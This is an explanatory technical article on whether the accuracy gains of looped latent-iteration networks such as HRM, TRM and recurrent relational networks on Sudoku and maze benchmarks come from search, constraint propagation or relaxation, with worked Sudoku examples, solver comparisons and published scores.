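# Do gains from extra latent iterations come from search or from constraint propagation?

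## What are latent iterations, and what do they gain?

In a latent iteration, a neural network block updates a set of vectors, called the latent state, and the network feeds the result back into the same block. The network repeats this many times with the same weights, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once to produce an answer. An output layer can turn the latent state into an answer after any iteration. Large language models often write out their intermediate work as text, but these networks keep it in the vectors, and their training data contain only puzzles and finished answers.

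Since mid-2025, small networks of this kind have solved hard Sudokus, large mazes and some of the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark after training on about a thousand examples of each. Many of them solve more puzzles when they run for more iterations, even beyond the number used in training. Researchers disagree about what the added iterations do. The network may try values and undo them when they fail (search). It may pass the consequences of the rules from cell to cell until one answer remains (constraint propagation). Or its state may drift toward a stable configuration that decodes to the right answer (relaxation).

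Much of the evidence comes from two models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, usually called HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced it to the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM.

### The loop and its training

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write HRM as a single line, and the same line fits TRM:

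z(t+1) = F(z(t), x)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, z(t) is the latent state after t steps, and F is the network. A decoder D scores every possible symbol for each cell and picks the highest-scoring one, giving the answer ŷ(t) = D(z(t)). A step is one pass of this outer loop; papers also call it a segment or a supervision step.

F uses the same weights at every step (weight sharing), so a longer run uses more computation but no more parameters. F also receives the puzzle x at every step (input injection), so the clues remain available as the state changes. Both ideas predate 2025. Recurrent relational networks applied repeated updates to an explicit graph of Sudoku cells in 2018.

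Deep supervision trains the loop. After every step, the training procedure decodes an answer, compares it with the solution and adjusts the weights. It then passes the state to the next step but blocks gradients from flowing back across the boundary. Every step is therefore trained to bring the answer closer to the solution immediately. Ren and Liu make the stronger claim that each step is trained to solve the whole puzzle in one go. No gradient directly rewards an early step for making a guess that helps only several steps later, so training does not explicitly target search. This does not rule out search, since shared weights can produce behaviour over many steps that no single loss term targets.

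Within a step HRM also uses a shortcut, the one-step gradient: it computes how the loss depends on the last update of each state and treats everything before as constant. The argument for this starts from a fixed point, a state with z = F(z, x). Differentiating that equation with respect to the weights θ gives

dz/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ, with (I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …

where J is the derivative of F with respect to z. Keeping only the first term, I, leaves the gradient of a single update. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that HRM makes only four updates before it applies the approximation, and that the states in Wang and colleagues' own plot, from a longer run, are still visibly moving. So the derivation assumes that the state settles. It is no evidence that a trained HRM does so.

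The last component is learned halting, in which a small output head predicts whether the current answer is correct. Training moves on to a new puzzle once the head's output signals a stop. HRM trains the head with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing, while TRM trains it as a right-or-wrong classifier. The head is not used for the published scores, where both models run all 16 steps, the maximum allowed in training. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM averages fewer than two steps per Sudoku during training.

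### Two models

HRM has 27 million parameters in two four-layer Transformer modules. One module updates a fast state u, and the other updates a slow state s. The fast module runs twice, u ← L(u + s + x), and then the slow module runs once, s ← H(u + s). HRM runs this cycle twice per step, for a total of six network calls. It decodes the answer from s alone. Over 16 steps, the puzzle passes through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers.

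Wang and colleagues motivate the two speeds by analogy with the brain, with the slow module setting the strategy and the fast one doing the detailed work before the slow one gives it a new context. Later ablations suggest that the hierarchy may not matter much.

TRM drops the analogy and uses one two-layer network with two states, y, which is the current answer in embedded form, and z, which is scratch memory. The network updates the memory six times, z ← f(x + y + z), and then the answer once, y ← f(y + z). Only the presence or absence of x in the input distinguishes the two kinds of update. Three such cycles make a step, so a step takes 21 network calls and a full run passes through 672 layers, considerably more than in HRM. Gradients flow through all seven calls of the last cycle instead of only the last two. On Sudoku, that change alone raises the share of puzzles solved from 56.5% to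 87.4%.

TRM comes in two variants, whose results differ by task. The attention variant (7 million parameters) uses the cells' current contents to determine which other cells each one reads from. The other, usually called TRM-MLP, replaces attention with learned weights that mix all positions the same way for every input, and needs only 5 million parameters on Sudoku. TRM-MLP scores 87.4% on Sudoku, against 74.7% for the attention variant, but solves no mazes.

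### Three kinds of puzzle

Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme, a dataset of 9 × 9 Sudokus that each have a unique solution. They pooled about 1.1 million easier puzzles with 3.1 million that the Sudoku community regards as hard, and set aside a tenth of the total, 422,786 puzzles, for testing. The standard task allows only 1,000 training puzzles. Researchers add about 1,000 augmented copies of each, made by operations that preserve the rules, such as swapping every 3 with every 7 or exchanging whole bands of rows. An answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells match the solution.

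To measure difficulty, Wang and colleagues ran *tdoku*, a fast solver that combines logical deduction with guessing, and counted how often it had to backtrack. It backtracked an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles. They describe the harder puzzles as requiring search, and they interpret HRM's intermediate grids as something like depth-first search. But the count depends on *tdoku*'s deduction rules, and a solver with stronger rules would guess less often on the same grids.

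Maze-Hard has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, and the shortest route from start to goal is always longer than 110. Wang and colleagues trained HRM on these mazes without augmentation, while Jolicoeur-Martineau added the eight rotations and reflections of each one. Each maze comes with one target route, even where several are equally short and any of them would in principle be correct. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by adding mazes with a single solution.

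This ambiguity measurably lowers scores. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, noticed that the target routes follow the tie-breaking rule of the program that generated them, and that reflecting a route breaks this rule. TRM scored 84.6% without augmentation but only 11.7% when they trained it on mazes with reflected and rotated routes. When they recomputed the routes for each transformed maze, it scored 94.5%. Some of the failures in older maze scores may therefore be valid routes that broke a tie differently.

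Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) lists 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-1, and 1,000 and 120 for the harder ARC-AGI-2. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and one must match the correct output exactly. HRM and TRM also train on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not on the test answers, and learn a separate embedding for each task. At test time they solve about 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of a test grid, undo the changes and submit the most common answers. Their ARC scores therefore reflect this vote as well as the loop. Wang and colleagues also found that extra steps improve ARC results very little, which is one reason most of the evidence on what steps do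 comes from Sudoku.

All three benchmarks use exact accuracy, the share of puzzles whose whole answer is right. Cell accuracy, the share of individual cells that are right, can be much higher. A Sudoku with one wrong cell scores 98.8% on cell accuracy and zero on exact accuracy. In a maze, most cells repeat the input, so a network can get nearly all of them right even if its route is broken.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that disabling HRM's slow state on mazes barely changed cell accuracy but lowered the share of valid routes by 32.5 percentage points. Cell accuracy is still useful for tracking how an answer develops within a run. In the paper's Sudoku tests, HRM and two other networks that iterate on a latent state made fewer and fewer cell errors over 16 steps, while two baselines without such iteration stayed at more than 30 wrong cells.

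### Scores, then and since

The table gives exact accuracy in percent, as Jolicoeur-Martineau published it in October 2025. The one-pass Transformer is Wang and colleagues' control, a network the same size as HRM, trained on the same data but with no loop. Models get two attempts on ARC-AGI.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass Transformer | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
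| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM (better variant) | 5M on Sudoku, 7M elsewhere | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |

The first row is the simplest measure of what the loop gains, but it slightly overstates the gain. The one-pass network solves 16.9% of the Sudokus when it is trained on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000. The loop is also combined with deep supervision, so the table cannot separate a benefit in training from a benefit of iterating at test time.

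The TRM figures also vary, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little. Glass and colleagues trained it twice with a slightly changed recipe and got 88.3% on Sudoku at the best checkpoint but 77.3% at the end of training, because accuracy on unseen puzzles collapsed late. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) started from a TRM that was trained with the public code and reached 84.1%.

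Later methods have surpassed these scores. On Sudoku-Extreme, Ren and Liu raised HRM's score to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to its training data and voting over relabelled puzzles and several saved versions of the network. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reached 98.75% by running many noisy copies of an already trained TRM in parallel and keeping the answer that its halting head scored highest. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) reached 99.90% in single runs of 10,000 steps, with a looped network trained to remove noise from corrupted solutions.

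On ARC the gains have been smaller. The best recursive model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% of ARC-AGI-2. Large language models had already scored much higher. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) cites 75.0% and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, although on a different set of test tasks.

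### A curve that fits every account

What makes these networks interesting here is how accuracy changes with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues trained an HRM with at most 8 steps, on the full Sudoku collection, and found that it solved more puzzles when they let it run for 16. Glass and colleagues give a longer series for their simplified successor to TRM, which has a single state and trains with up to 16 steps:

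| Steps at test time | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme solved (%) | 85.1 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 96.7 |

Each doubling of iterations cuts the unsolved share by roughly two fifths, from 14.9% to 8.8%, then 5.2% and 3.3%. This pattern still holds at four times the trained budget. It might suggest a solver that gets further by reasoning for longer.

Ren and Liu observed that once HRM has solved a Sudoku-Extreme test puzzle, later steps don't change the answer. If the same is true of the network in question, the curve's accuracy at step t is the share of puzzles first solved at or before that step. That share can't fall as t increases, regardless of what determines when each puzzle is solved.

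Under search, T depends on how many wrong candidates the network tries before it finds the right one. Under constraint propagation, T depends on how many rounds of forced deductions the puzzle needs, since each step can carry a consequence only a limited distance. Under relaxation, T is the time the state takes to settle into a stable configuration, perhaps after lingering near a wrong one. Puzzles differ in all three respects, so each account predicts early successes, a long tail of late ones, and a curve that flattens as the easy cases run out. With a suitable mix of puzzles, any of the three would reproduce the numbers in the table.

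## How do search, propagation and relaxation solve a puzzle?

Search, propagation and relaxation differ in how they work through a single puzzle, which an accuracy curve doesn't show. Running each by hand on the same few cells is the easiest way to see the differences.

Search, propagation and relaxation all work on constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints. *DiBS* (2026) describes Sudoku as one of these problems. The variables are the 81 cells. Each domain contains the digits 1 to 9, or a single digit where the puzzle gives a clue. The constraints require neighbours, which are cells that share a row, a column or a 3 × 3 box, to hold different digits. Each cell has 20 neighbours, which makes 810 neighbouring pairs in the grid. A cell's candidates are the digits it can still take.

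### Forced moves

Here is a constructed example with seven open cells in the top two rows of a 9 × 9 board. Clues outside the example rule out the digits missing from the lists.

| Cell | Position | Candidates at the start | After the forced moves | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | row 1, column 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| B | row 2, column 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| C | row 2, column 3 | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 4 | 1 |
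| D | row 2, column 7 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| E | row 1, column 8 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| F | row 1, column 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| G | row 2, column 9 | 6, 8 | 6 | 6 |

A, B and C are in the top-left box, and D, E and G are in the top-right box. A, E and F are in row 1, and B, C, D and G are in row 2.

Constraint propagation removes the candidates that the rules exclude, then fills in any cell whose value is forced. F's only candidate is 5, so F must be 5. Sudoku players call this a naked single. Writing 5 in F removes 5 from the candidates of its neighbours, including A. G has two candidates, but suppose no other open cell in its box can hold a 6. The box needs a 6, so G must be 6. This is called a hidden single. It removes 6 from C's candidates, because C is in the same row as G.

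Each removal can create new singles, which let the solver remove more candidates elsewhere on the board. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*, an essay that builds a fast solver in stages, implements the two rules under the names arc consistency and dual consistency. Sound rules never remove a correct digit, so a solver can apply them everywhere at once, in any order, without ever having to undo a removal.

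In the example, propagation soon stops. Cells A to E each have two candidates left, and we can suppose that the rest of the board offers no single either. Only one choice of digits for these five cells, shown in the last column, obeys the puzzle's rules, but propagation rules that look at one cell, row, column or box at a time can't find it.

### A guess and its retraction

Backtracking search continues by guessing a value. Suppose the solver writes 3 in D. Its neighbours B and E lose 3 as a candidate, so B must be 1 and E must be 2. The 1 in B forces C to be 4. But A now has one neighbour with a 1 and another with a 2, which leaves it with no candidates, so the guess was wrong.

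The solver must now erase the 3 in D and the digits that followed from it: the 1 in B, the 2 in E and the 4 in C. F and G keep their digits because these didn't depend on the guess. With 3 ruled out, D must be 4. Propagation then finishes in three more rounds, and chain depth is measured in rounds of this kind. C becomes 1 in the first round, A becomes 2 and B becomes 3 in the second, and E becomes 3 in the third.

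The program in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly* copies the whole grid before each trial, discards the copy if it reaches a contradiction, and then tries the next digit. According to the essay, a person who had a complete set of deduction rules would never need to erase anything, as someone who guesses does.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) turned such runs into text to train language models. Their program applies seven common human strategies to a partial board, guesses when these stop helping, and backtracks at dead ends. Unlike a latent state, the resulting traces label each guess and each backtrack.

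A more advanced rule would have made the guess in the example unnecessary. If A is 1, B must be 3, and if A is 2, E must be 3. Either way D has a neighbour with a 3, so D can't be 3. Sudoku players call this pattern an XY-wing, and a solver with a rule for it completes the example by propagation alone. A network that has learned enough rules of this kind might therefore never guess, even on puzzles where *tdoku* backtracks many times.

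### Passing degrees of belief

Propagation can also run on numbers instead of lists. In message passing, all cells send messages to their neighbours at once, update their states using the messages they receive, and repeat. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) illustrates this with a cell that holds a 7 and sends every neighbour a message ruling out 7.

Belief propagation is the classical version. It tries to compute marginals: for each cell and digit, the share of all legal answers in which the cell holds that digit. The message from cell u to its neighbour v about digit d is

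m(u→v)(d) = Σ over d′ ≠ d of ∏ over w of m(w→u)(d′)

Here d′ runs over u's candidates and w over u's neighbours other than v. The message measures how easily u can still be filled if v holds d. Cell v's belief in d is the product of all the messages it receives about d, rescaled so that v's beliefs add up to one.

This works well on the five stuck cells. Every cell starts with equal weight on its two candidates. B has two neighbours that could take its 1 (A and C) but only one that could take its 3 (D), so after one round its weight on 3 rises to 67%. A and D also have 67% on their correct digits, E is still evenly split, and C has 67% on 4, which is wrong. In the second round, D's increased weight on 4 lowers C's weight on 4, and all five cells now have more weight on the correct digit, between 56% and 75%. After the fourth round, these weights are between 80% and 91%.

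So belief propagation gets past the point where the singles stop, without a guess or a contradiction. If we had printed each cell's most likely digit after every round, C's would have changed from 4 to 1. The algorithm never fixed C at 4 and nothing depended on that value, so the change would only look like a correction.

Belief propagation is exact when the constraint graph has no loops. Sudoku's graph has loops everywhere, since all cells in a row, column or box are neighbours. Cell A's message to cell B affects what B sends to cell C, and then what C sends back to A. The algorithm treats that returning message as independent evidence, so beliefs can become too confident, oscillate or settle on a wrong answer.

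*An Improved Three-Weight Message-Passing Algorithm* (2013) restores some of the hard logic. The algorithm's messages carry weights, and a value forced by the rules gets infinite weight, so uncertain messages can't dilute it. This often speeds up solving, especially on puzzles where propagation alone can find most or all of the solution.

### Lowering the number of conflicts

Relaxation starts with a complete answer, however bad, and improves it. For Sudoku, a natural measure of error is the number of pairs of neighbouring cells that hold the same digit. The simplest version changes one cell at a time and accepts only changes that lower this number.

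Suppose the five cells start as A = 1, B = 1, C = 4, D = 3 and E = 2. The only conflict is between A and B. Changing A to 2 creates a conflict with E, and changing B to 3 creates one with D, so the number of conflicts stays at one. Any other change raises it. The procedure is stuck in a local minimum, a state that no small change improves. Only one pair of cells conflicts, yet all five cells are wrong. A low conflict count is therefore weak evidence that an answer is nearly right, which matters when researchers apply the count to HRM's intermediate grids.

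A procedure that also accepts sideways moves can escape. It changes B to 3, which conflicts with D. It then changes D to 4, which conflicts with C, then C to 1, which conflicts with A, and then A to 2, which conflicts with E. Each of these moves replaces one conflict with another, until changing E to 3 removes the last one. But the same rule allows the procedure to undo its last move or cycle through the same states, so practical methods add randomness, a short memory of recent moves, or penalties that change over time.

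### When two answers are legal

An empty 2 × 2 grid has two solutions if each cell must be 1 or 2 and no row or column may repeat a digit. One solution has 1 2 above 2 1, and the other has 2 1 above 1 2. Each cell is 1 in one solution and 2 in the other, so the exact marginal probability of each digit in each cell is one half.

Constraint propagation can't remove any candidates here, because each one belongs to a legal answer. Belief propagation that starts from equal weights keeps them equal, as does any deterministic update that treats the two digits alike. If swapping the names 1 and 2 leaves the current state unchanged, it also leaves the next state unchanged, so the two digits always have equal weight in every cell.

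For relaxation, the arithmetic is short. Number the cells 1 to 4 around the square and let cell i hold a 1 with probability ½ + xᵢ, independently of the others. The expected number of conflicts is then

E = 2 + 2(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄)

At xᵢ = 0 for every cell, E is 2 and its slope is zero in every direction, so a procedure that moves downhill stays there. But this point is a saddle, like the middle of a mountain pass. If x₁ increases slightly, descent lowers x₂ and x₄, which in turn raises x₁ and x₃, until E reaches zero at one of the two answers.

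Something has to break the tie, such as noise, an uneven starting state or an arbitrary choice. A trained network rarely faces an exact tie, because its learned weights don't treat digits and positions exactly alike. Breaking a tie also takes much less than a search. A backtracking solver could write 1 in any of the four cells and fill in the other three by propagation, with no chance of being wrong. Among the benchmarks, such ties matter for mazes but not for Sudoku-Extreme.

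### What the procedures can cost

A 9 × 9 board has 9 × 81 = 729 candidates. Propagation never restores a candidate, so it stops after at most 729 removals. If the puzzle has a solution, the limit is 648, because each of the 81 cells keeps at least one digit. On an N × N board the limit is N³, which grows slowly compared with the number of ways to fill the grid. Many removals can happen in the same round, so there are usually far fewer rounds than removals.

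No comparable limit is known for search. Sudoku on N × N grids is NP-complete, a result that *The Chaos Within Sudoku* (Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, 2012) credits to Yato and Seta (2003). A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. This result is about how solving time grows with board size, and it implies little about 9 × 9 puzzles, where a good solver rarely has to guess much. On 138,182 puzzles, the final program in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly* visited a median of 6 partial boards per puzzle, with a mean of 20 and a maximum of 6,724.

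Better propagation makes the search smaller. On one hard puzzle in the essay, the plain search took 226 seconds. Checking after each guess whether any cell had run out of candidates cut this to 42 seconds. The search took 0.16 seconds with naked singles, 0.016 with hidden singles added, and 0.007 when it also used a rule for pairs of cells that share the same two candidates.

In principle, propagation could do everything. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, define the strongest deduction that never removes a correct digit:

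ded(a) = α(γ(a) ∩ S)

In this formula, a is the current candidate lists, γ(a) is the set of all grids they allow, and S is the set of solutions to the puzzle. The function α collects the digits that each cell takes in a set of grids. A candidate survives only if some remaining solution uses it. If the puzzle has a unique solution, applying the operator once fixes every cell. But computing this operator amounts to solving the puzzle, and no known method does that efficiently in general. Naked and hidden singles are fast approximations that sometimes stop eliminating candidates before the puzzle is solved.

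Davis and colleagues trained an 800,000-parameter network to approximate the operator, but its deductions aren't guaranteed to be sound. After each pass, their program removes the candidates that the network rates as unlikely. If the puzzle is still unsolved, the program fills one randomly chosen cell with the digit the network rates most likely and continues. With four times as much training, the first deduction solved 10.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles instead of 2.5%, and the median number of passes per solved puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162. With more training, the system relied more on deduction and less on guessing, so we can't infer from a low step count that a puzzle needed only singles, or from a high one that a network searched.

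### Procedures that wander

Several well-known methods explore, sometimes for a long time, without keeping a list of things to try, so they don't fit cleanly into any of the three descriptions.

Local search holds one complete assignment, changes a small part of it and uses a score to decide what to do next, usually with some randomness. *A Prefiltered Cuckoo Search Algorithm with Geometric Operators for Solving Sudoku Problems* first removes candidates by constraint filtering, then runs a local search on the rest. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, it solved the easy boards on every try but needed 97 tries to solve one of the hard boards 50 times. *A Hybrid alldifferent-Tabu Search Algorithm for Solving Sudoku Puzzles* combines filtering with a different local search, and filtering alone removed every superfluous candidate from the easiest boards. The local search only had to handle what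 fast propagation couldn't settle.

*Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models* simulates a network of spiking neurons that combines propagation and search. Neurons for the given digits suppress neurons for conflicting digits nearby. In some cells this leaves only one digit unsuppressed, as in a naked single. In other cells several digits continue to compete, and random firing determines which is active at any moment.

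The next method is deterministic. Elser, Rankenburg and Thibault (2007), in *Searching with iterated maps*, proposed it as an alternative to both tree search and random search, and listed Sudoku among its uses. It suits problems that split into two constraints, each easy to satisfy alone. Each constraint has a projection, an operation that moves a point to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint.

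Gravel and Elser (2008), in *Divide and concur*, gave a general recipe for finding such a split. Every constraint gets its own copy of the variables. One projection changes each copy as little as possible to satisfy its own constraint, and the other replaces all the copies with their average. Simply alternating between the two tends to get stuck at points that are not solutions. Their remedy, the difference map, has the following form in its simplest setting:

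y(n+1) = y(n) + P_a(2P_b(y(n)) − y(n)) − P_b(y(n))

If y stops changing, the last two terms must cancel, so the same point lies in both constraint sets and is a solution. The process may take a long time to settle, however. *The Fun is Finite* (2020) applies a closely related iteration to Sudoku with five constraint sets, four for the rules and one for the clues. It proves that, under certain conditions, the process converges to a fixed point, where the average of the five copies gives the answer.

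Gravel and Elser compared the difference map with WalkSAT, a leading random local search, on logic problems with 50 to 25,600 true-or-false variables. For both, the number of variable changes grew similarly with problem size, although the difference map used 4 to 200 times more computing time. Similar scaling is therefore weak evidence of whether a solver makes random trials, since the difference map is fully deterministic and updates many variables at once.

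Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai went further and turned Sudoku into a set of differential equations. They use 729 true-or-false variables, one for each digit in each cell, and 324 constraints, each of which requires exactly one of nine variables to be true. After rewriting the rules as M standard logic clauses, they let every open variable take any value sᵢ between −1 and 1 and follow

ds/dt = −∇V, with V = Σ aₘKₘ² and daₘ/dt = aₘKₘ

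Kₘ is zero when clause m holds and positive otherwise, so the first equation is ordinary relaxation on an energy V. The second equation changes V during the run by increasing the weight aₘ exponentially for as long as clause m is broken, until that clause dominates V and the state moves out of any local minimum. If a solution exists, the system reaches one from almost every starting point.

On hard puzzles, the solver's state wanders chaotically before it settles. On Platinum Blonde, one of the hardest known Sudokus, it fluctuated until about time 150. On an easy puzzle, nearly every plotted starting point led to the right digit in the chosen cell by time 20. For each puzzle, the share of random starts still unsolved at time t falls roughly as e^(−κt). The rate κ varies by orders of magnitude between puzzles and correlates well with human difficulty ratings.

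This system's equations contain only one current state and a set of weights, but it could still be described as trying out digits. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai treat the strongest digit in a cell as the one the solver is "considering", and on hard puzzles that digit changes repeatedly. An earlier paper on the same solver, *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction* (2012), describes its behaviour in terms of basins of attraction, the regions of starting points that lead to the same group of solutions.

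### Two criteria for search

All of these methods are search in a loose sense, and many researchers call them that. We need a narrower definition, with two parts, to decide what a latent iteration does.

One criterion is that the procedure represents alternatives and compares them. It must hold at least two incompatible hypotheses, either side by side or by working on one while keeping a record of those it hasn't tried, and the consequences of each must affect which one it keeps. Listing two candidates for A is not enough, because the list expresses uncertainty but the procedure hasn't worked out what follows from either digit.

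The other is that the procedure undoes a failed commitment together with its consequences. When the 3 in D fails, the procedure removes it along with the 1 in B, the 4 in C and the 2 in E, which depended on it, and leaves F and G as they are.

Neither criterion implies the other. A solver could compare alternatives without retracting anything by copying the board, trying D = 3 on one copy and D = 4 on the other, and keeping the copy that survives. Another could retract without comparing alternatives if it guessed, failed, erased the guess and everything that followed from it, and then guessed again at random with no memory of the failure.

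| Procedure | Represents and compares alternatives? | Undoes a failed commitment with its consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Naked and hidden singles | No, only lists candidates | No, makes no guesses |
| Backtracking search | Yes | Yes |
| Belief propagation | Weighs digits within each cell, not whole hypotheses | No |
| Local search on conflicts | Compares small changes to one answer | No |
| Difference map, continuous-time solver | No | No |
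| Lattice Deduction Transformer | Yes, in parallel runs | Discards the whole run |

The last row is a borderline case. The program runs many copies of a puzzle side by side, each with its own guesses, until one reaches a solution. When it detects a contradiction in a copy, it replaces that copy with a fresh one. This discards the guesses and their consequences, along with every sound deduction made in that copy. The surrounding program is therefore searching, though the network inside it may only deduce. The same distinction applies when researchers restart HRM or TRM many times and vote over the answers.

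Decoded grids alone aren't enough to tell whether a procedure meets the second criterion. The walk by sideways moves removed D's 3, B's 1, C's 4 and E's 2, the same four digits that backtracking erased. But the walk kept no record of which digit depended on which, and it changed B before D. To separate the two cases, an experimenter has to change the commitment and see whether its consequences change too.

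## Do networks built as constraint graphs learn to propagate?

A network seems most likely to learn constraint propagation if its wiring already connects each Sudoku cell to its 20 neighbours. Palm and colleagues built such a network eight years before HRM appeared. They specified the connections but no propagation rule, so the network had to learn from solved puzzles what messages to pass between cells.

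### One node per cell

The recurrent relational network has 81 nodes, one for each cell, and an edge in each direction between any two cells that share a row, a column or a box. Node j receives an input vector xⱼ, which encodes the cell's digit (or a blank) and its row and column. It also carries a state hⱼ, which starts out equal to xⱼ. In each step, every node i sends a message to every neighbour j, every node adds up the messages it receives, and every node updates its state:

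mᵢⱼ(t) = f(hᵢ(t−1), hⱼ(t−1))

mⱼ(t) = Σ over neighbours i of mᵢⱼ(t)

hⱼ(t) = g(hⱼ(t−1), xⱼ, mⱼ(t))

The message function f and the update function g are small neural networks shared across all cells and steps. Simple propagation fits this form. Once a cell has only one candidate left, f would send that digit, and g would cross off the digits that arrive. Belief propagation also fits, because the logarithms of its messages add up as the messages do in the second line.

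A readout function r turns each state into nine probabilities, oⱼ(t) = r(hⱼ(t)). If yⱼ is the correct digit for cell j, the loss at step t is

l(t) = −Σ over cells j of log oⱼ(t)[yⱼ]

Training runs the network for 32 steps and applies this loss at each one. Unlike in HRM and TRM, gradients flow back through all 32 steps, so training could in principle reward an early guess that only helps many steps later.

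Any cell in the graph can also reach any other within two edges, through the cell where the row of one crosses the column of the other. Information could therefore cross the board in two steps, so if the network needs many more, the distance between cells isn't the reason.

### More steps than in training

Palm and colleagues started from 49,151 known puzzles with 17 givens (clues), the fewest that can determine a unique solution. They made easier versions by adding up to 17 more digits from the solution, which gave them 216,000 puzzles split equally among the counts from 17 to 34 givens. After 32 steps, the trained network solved 94.1% of the 17-given puzzles, and accuracy quickly approached 100% as the number of givens rose. Even puzzles with 33 givens took about 10 steps. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles was still rising at step 32, so Palm and colleagues ran the network for 64 steps, and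 it solved 96.6% of them.

They compared this with other methods that a larger neural network could contain as a trainable part:

| Method | Givens | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent relational network, 64 steps | 17 | 96.6 |
| Belief propagation, modified for Sudoku | 17 | 92.5 |
| Belief propagation, cells update in random order | 17 | 61.7 |
| Belief propagation, all cells update at once | 17 | 53.2 |
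| Belief propagation with learned messages | 17 | 0 |
| Same graph network with a single step | 17 | 0 |
| Ten-layer convolutional network | 24–36 | 70 |

Three of the belief propagation scores come from other papers, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 53.2% and 96.6% is large, which suggests that the trained network does something better than textbook belief propagation on the same kind of graph. The modified version, which comes closest to the network's score, runs for 250 steps. Unlike plain belief propagation, it repeatedly fixes the most probable digit before continuing.

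The single-step network has the same connections as the full one and solves nothing, so the graph helps little without iteration. Applying the loss at every step also matters. When Palm and colleagues applied it only at the last step, the network was harder to train, scored worse and didn't learn to converge.

They also built a task where they knew how many dependent steps each question takes. A scene contains eight coloured shapes, and the question asks which one lies N jumps from a given start, where each jump goes to the nearest shape not yet visited. The network generally answered well when it had at least one step per jump. But it needed only one step for a set of text questions, the hardest of which combine three facts. A network can apparently make several inferences in one step, so its number of steps is at best a rough count of its inferences.

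### Grading boards by chain depth

To find out whether Sudoku steps correspond to deductions, we need to know how many dependent deductions each board requires. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) measures this on Palm and colleagues' 18,000 test boards, using a reference solver that works in rounds. In each round, the solver finds every naked and hidden single on the board and fills them all in at once. If there are none, it copies the correct digit from the solution into a cell with the fewest candidates, which also counts as a round. A board's chain depth is the number of rounds needed to fill it.

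The seven-cell example from the previous section has a chain depth of 5 if the solver reveals cell D when it gets stuck. It fills F and G in the first round, reveals D in the second, and completes the other four cells in the next three rounds. On the real boards, the smallest depth is 3, the median is 7, and 2,463 boards have a depth of 15 or more.

Chain depth counts a revealed digit as one round, however many wrong digits a backtracking solver would have tried first. It therefore measures the length of the chain of consequences and excludes the work of searching. If a network searched, its solving time on boards that need a reveal should depend on how many wrong digits it happened to try, as well as on chain depth.

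Naked and hidden singles alone, without any search, complete 88.5% of these boards, so a high score on this test set is mostly evidence that a network does ordinary propagation or something equally good. The recurrent relational network solves 96.6% of the boards with the fewest givens and a larger share of the rest, so at least 8 of every 100 boards it solves can't be completed with singles alone.

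Palm and colleagues also set the row and column inputs to zero in the trained network, and it still solved 96.7% of the 17-given boards. The edges carry no labels, so without those inputs each cell receives one sum of messages from its 20 neighbours, with nothing to mark which of them share its row. This makes hidden singles awkward to compute, because a hidden single depends on whether any other cell in one particular row, column or box can take the digit. Belief propagation avoids this problem because its messages only require pairs of neighbours. The network may still work out from the cells' contents which neighbours belong together, so the result is only weak evidence that it learned something closer to belief propagation than to the singles rules.

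### Do deeper boards take longer?

Salvatori and Forasassi's own network relaxes by design. Each of its layers i holds a value xᵢ and receives a prediction x̂ᵢ from the layer before it, and the layers form a closed loop. To solve a puzzle, the network changes the values so as to lower the total mismatch,

E = ½ Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

A sweep is one pass of updates around the loop. When E reaches zero, another sweep changes nothing, so the state is a fixed point. The loop mixes all 81 cells through learned weights and contains no constraint graph. The only information it gets about the layout is each cell's row, column and box.

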